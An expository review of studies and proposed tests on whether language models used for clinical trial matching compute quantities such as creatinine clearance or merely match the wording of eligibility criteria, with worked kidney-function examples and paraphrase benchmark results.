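# Do language models compute clinical quantities, or match the wording of trial eligibility criteria?

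## Eligibility criteria, the quantities behind them, and the rival explanations

A clinical trial measures how a treatment affects people's health, and its protocol lists the conditions for taking part, called eligibility criteria. A patient must meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criteria. Trial staff have mostly checked these criteria by reading patients' records, which takes a long time. In the past few years, researchers have built systems in which a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) reads the records first.

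Many eligibility criteria depend on a value that the patient's record does not contain. A protocol may require a creatinine clearance of at least 50 mL/min, which is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, while the record gives only age, sex, weight and blood creatinine level. The missing value is a clinical intermediate, meaning a quantity or grade that lies between the recorded facts and the eligibility verdict. A model that returns the right verdict may have worked out the intermediate. It may also have matched a phrase such as "renal impairment" in the record to similar words in the protocol, or responded to the general picture of an old patient with a poor blood test. These routes lead to the same answer for many patients, but to different answers once the wording, units or mix of patients changes, as happens when a hospital adopts a system tested elsewhere.

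Nobody appears to have published a study of eligibility criteria that runs all the tests needed to distinguish these explanations. The evidence comes from related experiments on other medical tasks, kinds of number and models, so the relevance of each result depends heavily on the task, numbers and model tested.

### From a list of criteria to a verdict

*Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models in trial recruitment, ranks eligibility criteria by difficulty. The easiest, such as age or sex, need only a table lookup. Harder ones need semantic matching, for example deciding whether a patient's medication is one that the protocol names in other words. The hardest need inference, which includes reasoning over negation and over a patient's history. A creatinine clearance criterion is hard to place on this scale because its last step is a comparison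 as simple as the one for age, but someone has to calculate the clearance first.

The same survey gives a rule for combining verdicts on single criteria into a verdict on the whole trial. A patient who meets any exclusion criterion is ineligible, a patient who misses any inclusion criterion is "irrelevant" to the trial, and everybody else is eligible. Under this rule, one wrong verdict on kidney function can change the outcome for a patient who meets every other requirement. Matching is less strict in practice. In *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models*, Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025) point out that requiring a match on every criterion often excludes patients who might still qualify. They also describe a system that did better at the trial level by giving important criteria more weight.

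Most of the 31 studies in that review share a four-stage design: collect the patient and trial data, clean them up, retrieve the relevant parts of the record, and match patients to trials. The middle two stages rely heavily on wording. Systems map "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" so that a difference in vocabulary does not prevent a match. Many also search by exact keywords (lexical retrieval), by closeness of meaning (semantic retrieval), or by both. These are reasonable design choices, but they give a system many ways to relate words to words before it reaches any step where a quantity might matter.

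TrialGPT is a good example of the whole design. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, built it mainly on a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model first generates up to 32 keywords from a short patient note, and a combined lexical and semantic search uses them to find candidate trials. For each criterion in each candidate trial, the model then writes an explanation of how the patient relates to the criterion, lists the relevant sentences from the note, and then assigns a label. The labels for inclusion criteria are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". For exclusion criteria, "excluded" and "not excluded" replace the first two. A last component turns the labels into a score for the trial.

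Three physicians checked the model's criterion-level output on 1,015 patient-criterion pairs, drawn from 53 patients in a public test collection. They judged 87.8% of the explanations correct, 9.66% partially correct and 2.56% incorrect. The model's labels agreed with the physicians' consensus in 87.3% of pairs, while the individual physicians agreed with it in 88.7% to 90.0%. These results are from 2024, and several generations of models have followed the one tested, so they should not be used to estimate what current systems can do. They are relevant here because they show what the evaluation could and could not detect.

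A physician who marks an explanation as correct is judging whether the statement about the patient is true and relevant to the criterion, not whether the model reached its label by the route the text describes. Jin and colleagues also break accuracy down by type of criterion and by label, but not by whether the verdict needs a calculation, so the overall figure combines lookups and inferences. Most of the incorrect explanations were for criteria labelled "not included" or "not excluded", which usually require an implicit inference. When the team sorted the 26 incorrect cases, the largest group (30.7%) consisted of answers of "not enough information" where the answer did follow from the note. Another 15.4% came from gaps in medical knowledge, such as a failure to recognise a synonym. A model that looks for matching words and finds none would wrongly answer "not enough information", but so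 would a model that can make the inference but is too cautious, and these 26 cases cannot separate the two explanations.

Another limitation is that the notes in the collection behind the 1,015 pairs average about 89 words, which is often too short to include the facts that a kidney formula needs. They are also idealised case narratives written for a benchmark. Synthetic material of this kind is common in the field. Of the 31 studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, 16 used synthetic patient data, 14 used real data and one used both. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the most widely used public benchmarks also carry no annotation of how complex each criterion is. Scores on those benchmarks therefore cannot show how many of the correct verdicts depended on a quantity.

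### Two formulas for kidney function

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. When filtration slows, creatinine builds up, so doctors use it as a marker of kidney function. But its level also depends on how fast the body makes it. A small, elderly person with little muscle makes less, and can have a normal creatinine level despite badly reduced kidney function. Both formulas relevant here are meant to correct for this.

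The Cockcroft-Gault formula dates from 1976 and estimates creatinine clearance in mL/min. With age in years, weight in kilograms and serum creatinine (Scr) in mg/dL, it is:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × Scr), multiplied by 0.85 for women

The top line of the formula estimates creatinine production. It is based on how the amount of creatinine excreted per kilogram in 24 hours varied with age in 249 patients aged 18 to 92. Dividing production by the concentration in the blood gives the volume of blood that the kidneys clear in a given time. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, a review, lists two main weaknesses: the formula is imprecise in obese patients, for whom the weight needs adjusting, and the original creatinine measurements did not follow today's laboratory standard. Two careful clinicians can get different clearances from the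 same record if they enter different weights. MDCalc, a widely used site of medical calculators, recommends actual weight for underweight patients, ideal weight for those in the normal range and an adjusted weight for overweight and obese patients.

The 2021 CKD-EPI formula estimates a slightly different thing, the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is the rate at which the kidneys' filtering units pass fluid. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, fitted it to 8,254 people from ten studies in which researchers had measured filtration directly. They used linear regression on logarithms, with one slope for low creatinine values and another for high ones, and left out the adjustment for Black race that the previous version contained. In the layout of the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation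 (2021)*, the result is:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 for women

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The "min" and "max" terms make the effect of creatinine change at κ. Creatinine has only a weak effect on the estimate below κ, but above κ a doubling of creatinine cuts the estimate by more than half. Each year of age lowers the estimate by about 0.6%.

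This formula does not use weight. Its result is scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 m², so the unit is mL/min/1.73 m². The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* converts the eGFR to mL/min for an individual patient by dividing it by 1.73 and multiplying by the patient's body surface area. It also points to a consensus document meant to help clinicians move from Cockcroft-Gault to the newer estimates for medication decisions. A matching system may therefore encounter either formula, depending on when and why the protocol was written.

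Neither number is the true filtration rate. Inker and colleagues tested the creatinine formulas on another 4,050 people and found that 85% to 90% of estimates came within 30% of the measured value. When they sorted patients into the standard stages of kidney function, the estimated stage matched the measured one only 59% to 69% of the time. Their participants were outpatients without serious coexisting illness, and many trial candidates are much sicker.

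### A grade without a formula

Cancer trials often set a limit on performance status, most commonly using the scale that the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group (ECOG), an American network of cancer researchers, published in 1982. Patients at grade 0 are fully active, as they were before the illness. At grade 1 they cannot manage strenuous activity but can walk about and do light work. At grade 2 they can look after themselves and are up for more than half of their waking hours, but cannot work. At grade 3 they can manage only limited self-care and spend more than half of their waking hours in a bed or chair. Grade 4 means complete disability, and grade 5 is death.

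When a protocol admits patients with ECOG performance status grades 0 and 1, we can ask the same question as for a kidney threshold, which is whether a model works out the value or matches the wording. A lookup is enough if the note contains "ECOG 1", but some notes mention only that the patient's daughter does the shopping and that he sleeps through most afternoons, so the model has to infer the grade. Performance status is harder to study than kidney function because no equation gives the correct grade. Kidney function is the better place to start because the right answer can be calculated.

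### Two patients and a threshold of 50

Two invented patients show how far the recorded facts and the calculated quantities can diverge.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and age | Woman, 74 | Man, 30 |
| Weight | 52 kg | 95 kg |
| Height | 160 cm | Not recorded |
| Creatinine | 1.1 mg/dL (97 micromol/L) | 1.5 mg/dL (133 micromol/L) |
| Cockcroft-Gault | About 37 mL/min | About 97 mL/min |
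| 2021 CKD-EPI | About 53 mL/min/1.73 m² | About 64 mL/min/1.73 m² |

For patient A, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives (140 − 74) × 52 / (72 × 1.1) = 43.3, which the factor for women reduces to 36.8 mL/min. In the CKD-EPI formula, her creatinine is 1.57 times κ, which contributes a factor of 0.581, and her age contributes a factor of 0.631. The result is 142 × 0.581 × 0.631 × 1.012 = 52.7 mL/min for a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. Her own body surface area is about 1.52 square metres, which lowers the estimate to about 46 mL/min.

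Many laboratories would report Patient A's creatinine as normal or at the upper edge of normal. Yet with a threshold of 50, she clearly fails on Cockcroft-Gault. She passes on the CKD-EPI figure as a laboratory would print it, but fails when that figure is converted to mL/min. Patient B's creatinine looks raised, but he passes on both formulas. The choice of body weight hardly matters for him, since Cockcroft-Gault would put him at 50 only if he weighed about 49 kg.

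"Kidney function" therefore refers to more than one quantity. If a protocol asks for "adequate renal function (at least 50)" and names no formula or unit, there is no single correct verdict for patient A. A model that passes her may have ignored her age and weight, or it may have applied CKD-EPI correctly. Marking that answer wrong could penalise a correct calculation of a different quantity. Any test needs a criterion that specifies the formula, such as "creatinine clearance of at least 50 mL/min by Cockcroft-Gault", which patient A fails and patient B meets.

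An answer is correct in this sense if it agrees with the protocol's own formula, even if the formula's estimate differs from the patient's actual kidney function. If a CKD-EPI estimate of 53 is within 30% of the measured value, the measured value could be anywhere from about 41 to about 76.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Explaining where in a model a figure such as 37 might exist requires a few terms. A language model first splits its input into tokens, each of which may be a common word, part of a rarer one, or a few digits. "1.1 mg/dL" may become half a dozen tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of processing steps called layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the vector with information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last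 token's hidden state at the top of the stack to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the system selects one, perhaps the first piece of "included". That token is added to the input, and the process repeats.

A clinical intermediate can thus be a pattern in the hidden states that lead to a verdict, which no reader sees, or a figure the model writes in its output, such as "37". Once the model has written the figure, every later step can use it.

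### Four routes to the right answer

Four explanations cover the ways a system could judge such a criterion correctly. This division is a proposal for organising the evidence, not an established taxonomy, and a single system may well work differently for different criteria.

A wording match bases its verdict on overlap or association between terms in the record and terms in the criterion. The terms need not be identical, since a model that links "kidney disease" to "reduced clearance" is still relating words to words. If patient A's doctor has written "chronic kidney disease" in the note, a wording match correctly judges that she doesn't meet the criterion. If the note contains only the numbers, no wording suggests poor kidney function, and the likely verdict is that she meets the criterion or that there is not enough information. For patient B, the verdict depends on whether somebody has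 described his creatinine as "raised". Wording matches can be accurate on average wherever doctors reliably record the diagnosis, so an average score reveals little about whether a model relies on them.

A model that combines cues uses the patient's facts, but roughly. It counts high creatinine and old age against the patient and bases its verdict on the total, without calculating an exact clearance. This can get both patients right. For example, the rule "fail anybody over 70 whose creatinine is at least 1.0" does so without estimating clearance. With more weight on creatinine and less on age, the same approach gets both wrong. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that three language models' direct estimates of filtration rate for simulated patients clustered around particular values. This is consistent with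 cue combination, but also with simple rounding.

The line between combining rough cues and calculating exactly is not sharp. On a logarithmic scale, Cockcroft-Gault is a sum: the log of (140 − age), plus the log of weight, minus the log of creatinine, plus a constant that depends on sex. A system that combined its cues in exactly this way would be using the formula. Cue combination differs from calculation in its precision and in whether the system forms a single quantity before comparing it with the threshold. The inputs also interact in the formula. One more year of age lowers the result by about 0.56 mL/min for patient A and about 0.88 for patient B, because he is heavier. A crude tally that subtracts the same amount per year of age for every patient misses this difference.

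Alternatively, the model may compute the intermediate value in its hidden states. It would then form something equivalent to 37 for patient A and 97 for patient B, compare it with 50, and output only the label. Both verdicts would be right because the model had done the calculation the protocol requires. But the model could equally do a real calculation with the wrong formula. If it used CKD-EPI, it would get 53 for patient A and wrongly pass that patient against a criterion that names Cockcroft-Gault.

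Finally, the system may write out the intermediate value or have a tool such as a calculator produce it. The verdicts are the same as for an accurate hidden computation, but a clinician can check the number. TrialGPT could do this because it writes its explanation before its label. However, the verdict may not depend on the written number. A model could base "not included" on the patient's age and then write a clearance that agrees.

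The unaltered records of patients A and B cannot separate these explanations, because a model that combines cues could get both patients right if its cue weights happened to suit them. Small changes to the records would separate them. The variants below are a proposed test, not a published one. "Exact quantity" covers any accurate Cockcroft-Gault calculation, whether the model does it in hidden states, in text or with a tool.

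| Case | Clearance and threshold | Wording match | Cue combination | Exact quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, numbers only | 37 against 50 | Meets, or not enough information | Depends on the weight given to age | Fails |
| A, but weighing 75 kg | 53 against 50 | No change | Little or no change | Switches to meets |
| A, with a lower threshold | 37 against 35 | No change | May shift, but at no precise point | Switches to meets |
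| B, numbers only | 97 against 50 | Meets, or not enough information | Depends on the weight given to creatinine | Meets |
| B, with "raised creatinine" in the note | 97 against 50 | Fails | Moves towards fails | Still meets |

The change in weight is the most informative of these because it doesn't suggest kidney disease, and most people would not think of a heavier patient as having better kidneys. Yet patient A meets the criterion once their weight reaches about 71 kg. Lowering the threshold is useful because it changes the criterion while keeping the patient the same. A system that has only learned which patients look unsuitable for trials with a kidney criterion would have no basis for changing its verdict at the right threshold.

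Verdicts alone cannot show whether a model did an accurate calculation in its hidden states or in its written output. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to change the conditions, for example by allowing the model to output only a label, which rules out a written calculation but not a hidden one. A drop in accuracy under that restriction suggests that the model relied on the written calculation.

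### What "represents" has to mean

The claim that a model represents creatinine clearance is much stronger than the claim that it answers kidney questions correctly, though the two are easy to confuse. The stronger claim is worth making only when three requirements are all met.

A simple method, usually a probe (a small model trained to predict a quantity from hidden states), must be able to recover the clearance itself from the model's internal state, not just one of its ingredients. Patients A and B show the difference. She looks healthier than he does by creatinine alone, although his clearance is far better. A signal that ranks her as healthier is therefore tracking creatinine, even if the experimenter has labelled it clearance. Both formulas rank him as healthier, so a test needs patients of varied weight to tell the formulas apart.

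The reading must stay about the same when the record is reworded. For patient A, it should stay near 37 whether her creatinine appears as 1.1 mg/dL or as 97 micromol/L, and whether the note gives her age or her date of birth. If the reading changes when only the phrasing has changed, the internal state reflects the phrasing. Comparing the model's verdicts on paraphrased records also tests this requirement, without examining the internal state, but agreement between them is weaker evidence because a verdict can stay the same while the quantity behind it changes.

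The model must also use the clearance to reach its verdict, since a hidden state can carry information that doesn't affect the output. Interventions can test this. Activation patching, for example, copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. If the model uses the clearance, copying the state that carries B's clearance into the run on patient A should change her verdict from "not included" to "included", even though the text of her record is unchanged. Her verdict should stay "not included" if the copied state carries a clearance of 45, which is higher than her own but still below 50.

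Each requirement can hold without the others. A quantity may be readable from the model even though the model doesn't use it. A verdict may be stable under paraphrase because the model gives every patient over 70 the same answer. An intervention may flip the verdict because it transferred a general representation of a healthy young man rather than a specific clearance value. When the model writes out its calculation, the requirements apply to the text. The quantity can then be read directly, and the intervention is to replace the written 37 with 97 and check whether the verdict changes to match.

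## Paraphrase tests: new words, same patient

A paraphrase test rewords a patient's clinical facts without changing them and checks whether the model's verdict changes. Patient A's creatinine clearance is about 37 mL/min, below the threshold of 50, so a model that rejects her under one accurate wording should reject her under every other. If the verdict changes with the wording, it depends on something other than her kidney function.

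A model that rejects every patient would pass this test, so the experimenter also changes one decisive fact, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original, and checks that the verdict changes.

### Running the test on one criterion

The steps below are a proposed procedure. Published studies have used some of them, but none seems to have used all of them on a kidney criterion.

1. Write a criterion that has one right answer, such as "creatinine clearance of at least 50 mL/min by Cockcroft-Gault, using actual body weight".
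2. Work out the correct verdict from the facts. Patient A's clearance is 37, so she does not meet the criterion.
3. Write several versions of her record. Ask somebody who has not seen the original to calculate the clearance from each one, and discard any version that does not give 37.
4. Ask the model for a verdict on each version several times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.
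5. Change one number enough to matter, such as her weight from 52 kg to 75 kg, after which she meets the criterion.
6. Change the same number too little to matter. At 55 kg her clearance is 39 and she still fails.

The small change in step 6 catches a model that changes its answer after any edit. Step 1 needs the words "actual body weight" because patient A, at 75 kg and 160 cm, is overweight, and MDCalc recommends using adjusted weight for overweight patients. Her adjusted weight would be about 61 kg, which gives a clearance of about 44. A model that used it would keep rejecting her, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the change.

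### A ladder of rewordings

Rewordings range from changing a few words to replacing almost all of the text. Ordering them by distance from the original can show where a model's verdicts start to go wrong. The items here are invented. The correct verdict is "does not meet" for every item, and "meets" after the change in the last column.

| Rung | What the model reads | Decisive change |
|---|---|---|
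| Original | "74-year-old woman, weight 52 kg, serum creatinine 1.1 mg/dL" | 75 kg |
| Synonym | "Female patient aged 74, body mass 52 kg, SCr 1.1 mg/dL" | 75 kg |
| Unit change | "74-year-old woman, weight 115 lb, serum creatinine 97 micromol/L" | 165 lb |
| Spelled-out definition | Original record, but the criterion now reads: "Subtract age from 140, multiply by weight in kg, divide by 72 times the creatinine in mg/dL and, for women, multiply by 0.85. The result must be at least 50." | 75 kg |
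| Description to infer from | "Born in March 1952 and seen in June 2026, she is 160 cm tall with a body mass index of 20.3. Her creatinine equals the laboratory's upper limit of 1.1 mg/dL." | Body mass index of 29.3 |

A model with a good medical vocabulary can pass the synonym test without any arithmetic, so a pass is almost no evidence that it calculates. The unit change is harder because the numbers change while the patient stays the same. The definition test replaces the phrase "creatinine clearance" with its formula, so a model that matches wording has little to link to "renal impairment" or "kidney disease". But because the criterion supplies the formula, success shows only that the model can apply it, not that it would have recalled it.

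In the last version, the model has to work out the patient's age from two dates, her weight from her height and body mass index, and her sex from a pronoun before it can calculate her creatinine clearance. A failure could come from any of these steps, so it is most informative when the same model passes the earlier versions.

The ladder measures paraphrase generalisation, which means giving the same verdict when the wording changes but the facts do not, including for wordings unlike those used to build the test. To check performance on unfamiliar wordings, it makes sense to hold out one whole rung while developing a system. If the developers tune their prompts on synonyms and unit changes, a good score on more synonyms is weak evidence of paraphrase generalisation.

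Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification*, tested a trial-matching system on reworded patient descriptions from real benchmarks. In their system, a language model translates the patient and the criteria into logical statements, and a solver (a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true) decides eligibility. In one version, the model first writes down facts that the record implies but doesn't state. The team took cases that both versions had classified correctly and had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the patient descriptions, removing or weakening explicit evidence but leaving enough clues to support the same verdict. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98.0% with the inference step and to 91.5% without it.

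Most of that difference came from ineligible patients. The version without the inference step wrongly accepted 15 of them, compared with 2 for the version with it. We would expect this because, if no value for a quantity reaches the solver, the solver can assume any value that satisfies the criterion, and the patient passes. A system like this could accept patient A because nobody had written down her clearance. The experiment does not show whether the inference step could have supplied that number, because the paper's examples of inferred facts are acronyms, past treatments and how well a patient manages daily life.

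### Crossing word overlap with eligibility

In ordinary records, patients who meet a criterion tend to have records that share its wording, so a model can score well by matching words. To find out what the model relies on, the experimenter has to build records that share the criterion's wording when the patient doesn't meet it, or that use different wording when the patient does.

A two-by-two design crosses word overlap (high or low) with true eligibility (yes or no). The high-overlap version of a record can include the sentence "Trial requires creatinine clearance of at least 50 mL/min; kidney function reviewed in clinic," which repeats the criterion without indicating whether the patient meets it. The low-overlap version leaves that sentence out and reports the facts in everyday words. Each version is written twice, once with a weight of 75 kg, which makes patient A eligible, and once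 with 52 kg, which does not. Repeating this with many patients fills the four cells.

The percentages below are invented to illustrate how different models might perform. The last column gives the accuracy each model would reach on an ordinary sample, assuming that 45% of the records are from eligible patients and have high overlap, and another 45% are from ineligible patients and have low overlap.

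| Invented model | High overlap, eligible | High overlap, ineligible | Low overlap, eligible | Low overlap, ineligible | Ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording match | 95 | 10 | 15 | 90 | 84.5 |
| Cue combination | 78 | 74 | 77 | 75 | 76.4 |
| Exact quantity | 94 | 92 | 93 | 91 | 92.5 |
| Exact quantity, but poor at reading everyday words | 93 | 91 | 62 | 60 | 76.5 |
| "Meets" for nearly everybody | 97 | 12 | 95 | 10 | 53.5 |

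On the ordinary sample, wording match scores eight points higher than cue combination, although it hardly uses the patient's facts. Its weakness is clear when the results are split into the four cells, because it gets only 10% and 15% right in the two where word overlap and the correct answer disagree.

Two sums summarize the pattern. Let M be the percentage of records in a cell that the model answers with "meets". M equals the accuracy in eligible cells and 100 minus the accuracy in ineligible cells.

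overlap effect = ½ × [(M high, eligible + M high, ineligible) − (M low, eligible + M low, ineligible)]

truth effect = ½ × [(M high, eligible + M low, eligible) − (M high, ineligible + M low, ineligible)]

The wording match has an overlap effect of 80 points and a truth effect of 5, while the exact quantity has an overlap effect of 0 and a truth effect of 85. The poor reader and the cue combiner have similar average truth effects, 53 and 52, but only the poor reader's depends on overlap. Its truth effect is 84 when overlap is high and 22 when it is low, while the cue combiner's is 52 at both levels.

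Real models have come close to the row for a model that accepts nearly everybody. When Qu and colleagues asked three open-weight models for a direct verdict on patient questionnaires from 2023, the models were right on average for 91.3% of eligible patients and 24.7% of ineligible ones. An experimenter who tested only ineligible patients with high overlap would see a very low score and might blame the wording, even though the model would have accepted those patients in any wording.

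Rewriting the same requirement as an exclusion criterion ("creatinine clearance below 50 mL/min") is also useful. A model that treats overlap in wording as a sign that a criterion applies will then exclude the patients it used to accept, even though the medical requirement has not changed. The test needs many patients close to the threshold, with varied ages and weights, to distinguish an exact calculation from a count of cues that happens to give the right answer.

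### NLI4CT, a test with both halves

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition, held in early 2024, that tested systems on both rewordings that preserved meaning and rewordings that altered it. The competition was part of SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing. Each system read a section of a breast cancer trial report and judged whether a short statement followed from it ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"), a task known as natural language inference. The results are dated because the models are several generations old, but the measures are still useful. Because the systems judged claims about trials rather than patients, the results apply to eligibility only by analogy.

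The organisers started from a dataset called NLI4CT and rewrote its test statements in five ways. The statement that a treatment protocol "lasts a total of 14 days", for example, became:

- a paraphrase with the same meaning ("has a duration of 14 days");
- a numerical paraphrase ("2 weeks");
- a rewording that contradicts the report ("an entire year");
- a numerical contradiction ("3 hours");
- the original statement with an irrelevant medical definition attached.

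ChatGPT reworded 500 test statements, and people corrected the results. This produced 1,500 paraphrases, 1,500 contradictory rewordings and 1,500 statements with definitions, but only 224 numerical paraphrases and 276 numerical contradictions, which are the items closest to a kidney threshold. There are fewer of these because many statements contained no number to change and reviewers threw out poor rewrites.

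Two measures score the halves separately. Here y is an original statement, x is its rewritten version, and f is the system's answer, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction.

faithfulness = (1/N) × Σ |f(y) − f(x)|, over pairs where the correct label changes and the system had y right

consistency = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |f(y) − f(x)|), over pairs where the correct label stays the same

Faithfulness is the share of meaning changes after which a system changes its answer. Consistency is the share of rewordings with the same meaning after which it keeps its answer, whether or not that answer was correct. F1, which the organisers calculated on the original statements, combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Scores for six of the 25 systems illustrate the spread.

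| Team | Model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| NYCU-NLP | SOLAR 10.7B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| YNU-HPCC | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| UniBuc | SOLAR 10.7B | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Concordia University | BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 and the much smaller DeBERTa differ by one point on F1 but by 28 points on faithfulness. Across all 25 systems, models were better at changing their answers when the meaning changed (faithfulness, average 0.719) than at keeping them when only the wording changed (consistency, average 0.67). Four systems reached 0.9 on faithfulness, while only one reached even 0.8 on consistency.

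The BART system's consistency score of 0.39 looks odd. Its faithfulness of 0.03 means that it almost never switched from entailment to contradiction. A system that nearly always answers "entailment" rarely changes its answer, so its consistency under the formula should be close to 1. Perhaps the scoring program compared answers with the correct labels instead of with the system's earlier answers. If so, the published consistency figures partly measure accuracy.

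The organisers did not break the scores down by type of rewording, but one team did so for its own system. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, found that SOLAR's consistency was 0.70 on ordinary paraphrases and 0.67 on numerical ones. F1 fell further, from 0.69 to 0.54. On contradictions, faithfulness was 0.83 for ordinary rewordings and 0.80 for numerical ones. The team attributes these high faithfulness scores to the model treating almost any difference in wording as a conflict. If so, the model scores well without understanding the change, and the team warns against taking a high score as evidence of a better model. A small, harmless change of number (step 6 above) would detect this problem.

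Their examples suggest that associations between words influence predictions. Writing "her2" instead of "HER2" could change a prediction. When a report gave a treatment cycle of 21 days, the model accepted statements that the cycle lasted 28, 30 or 31 days, all lengths of a month, and rejected the other values they tried between 26 and 34. The error appeared only when the prompt included two worked examples, so it may have more to do with long prompts than with how the model handles numbers in general.

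### Later results on the same statements

Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, returned to the NLI4CT test set and had an expert mark which kinds of reasoning each item needs. There are six categories, three of which bear directly on the question here:

- Lexical equivalence means recognising that two phrases mean the same thing, such as "failed platinum therapy" and treatment with cisplatin that did not control the disease.
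- Quantitative comparison means checking a stated value against a stated threshold. The paper's example is a creatinine clearance of 28 mL/min against a limit of 30.
- Quantitative derivation needs several steps of arithmetic, sometimes with values that the reader has to estimate. In one example the reader must work out whether every patient on 0.04 mg/kg receives more of a drug than every patient on 0.01 mg/kg, using plausible extremes of body weight.

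The remaining categories cover knowledge of how clinical trials work, general world knowledge, and looking for evidence that should be in the report if the statement is true.

The creatinine example shows how easily a benchmark can seem to test whether a model can calculate kidney function without doing so. The report gives the clearance, so the model only has to compare 28 with 30. An item about patient A would belong under derivation, since her record contains only the values needed to calculate the clearance.

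The team tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using five styles of prompt. Quantitative comparison was the easiest category, with an average F1 of 0.663, and derivation was the hardest. Fine-tuning the small models on worked answers raised F1 by 0.092 on lexical equivalence and 0.096 on comparison, but by only 0.047 on derivation. These gains are what one would expect if such training mainly teaches models to relate phrases and compare numbers given in the text. The evidence is modest, though, because a single expert assigned the categories and an item can belong to several.

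GPT-4o-mini achieved the best overall F1, 0.80, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. This equals the top score of the 2024 competition, and the model reached it without fine-tuning. However, the paper compares F1 scores, not faithfulness and consistency. Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models on the reworded statements, so it is unknown how current systems would do on the numerical paraphrases.

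### Patients describing themselves

A more natural way to reword a patient description is to write it as the patient might. Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2025) did this in *Am I eligible?* with 50 descriptions from TREC 2022, an evaluation campaign for search systems. They changed "ear discharge" to "fluid in my ear" and "dyslipidaemia" to "cholesterol". They paired each description with trials that the patient could or could not enter, creating a dataset of 7,007 pairs called NLI4PR. This is much closer to eligibility screening than NLI4CT, because the model judges a patient against a trial's whole list of criteria.

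Four open models had F1 scores of 56.5 to 71.8 (out of 100) on patient language. On medical language, they scored 64.7 to 73.1 according to the paper's summary, though its detailed results give a top score of 73.7. Every model did worse on patient language, but the size of the drop varied widely. With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5-14B scored 1.3 points lower and Mixtral-8x7B scored 10.1 points lower. Mixtral's drop was 14.7 points when the prompt told it to act as a medical practitioner.

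These results are not enough to conclude that Mixtral matches words and Qwen computes. Each label covers a whole trial, so a model can get it right by detecting one failed criterion even if it misjudges the rest. The rewritten descriptions also differ in more than vocabulary, since they are longer (116 words on average, against 98) and express fear and worry. For one woman with osteoarthritis, Qwen did better on the patient's version. The medical version contained more examination findings, and from one of them Qwen inferred another disease that the trial excluded.

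### Two ways to misread the result

A model can pass a paraphrase test without computing anything if it has learned many ways of saying the same thing. Several teams in the 2024 competition generated their own rewordings and trained on them, even though the organisers had kept the details of the test secret. Systems with extra training data of various kinds scored 0.132 higher on faithfulness and 0.062 higher on consistency than those without, but the organisers doubt that training on particular rewordings would help with unfamiliar ones. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues dealt with the attached definitions by keeping only the first sentence that contained the word "trial". This is sensible engineering, but any stability it produces comes from the filter rather than the model.

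Models can also give consistent answers that are wrong. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) asked six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge clinical statements, and repeated each question ten times. Answers to the same question agreed 87% of the time on average, but only 25% were correct. In one item, a woman with an eGFR of 25 takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, and the statement to judge is that the treatment will benefit her. Models were usually right when asked directly whether that dose is dangerous at that level of kidney function, but often missed the danger when asked whether the claimed benefits followed.

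Some of that gap may come from the labels. The metformin item is labelled "contradiction", but one model answered "neutral" because metformin is not known to protect the kidneys, which is a defensible reading. The agreement figure also comes from repeating identical prompts, which is a weaker test than rewording them. Even so, a high consistency score does not imply that the model has combined the facts correctly.

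Failure is just as ambiguous, because a model that can do the calculation may still misread the text. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports the PANCR-AI study of 85 patients and 12 trials at one French cancer centre. GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral-7B-Instruct assessed 341 patient-trial pairs, and oncologists independently assessed the same pairs. The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on criteria with more words (P = .02) or characters (P < .01). No other feature of the criteria that the team examined was significantly associated with the errors.

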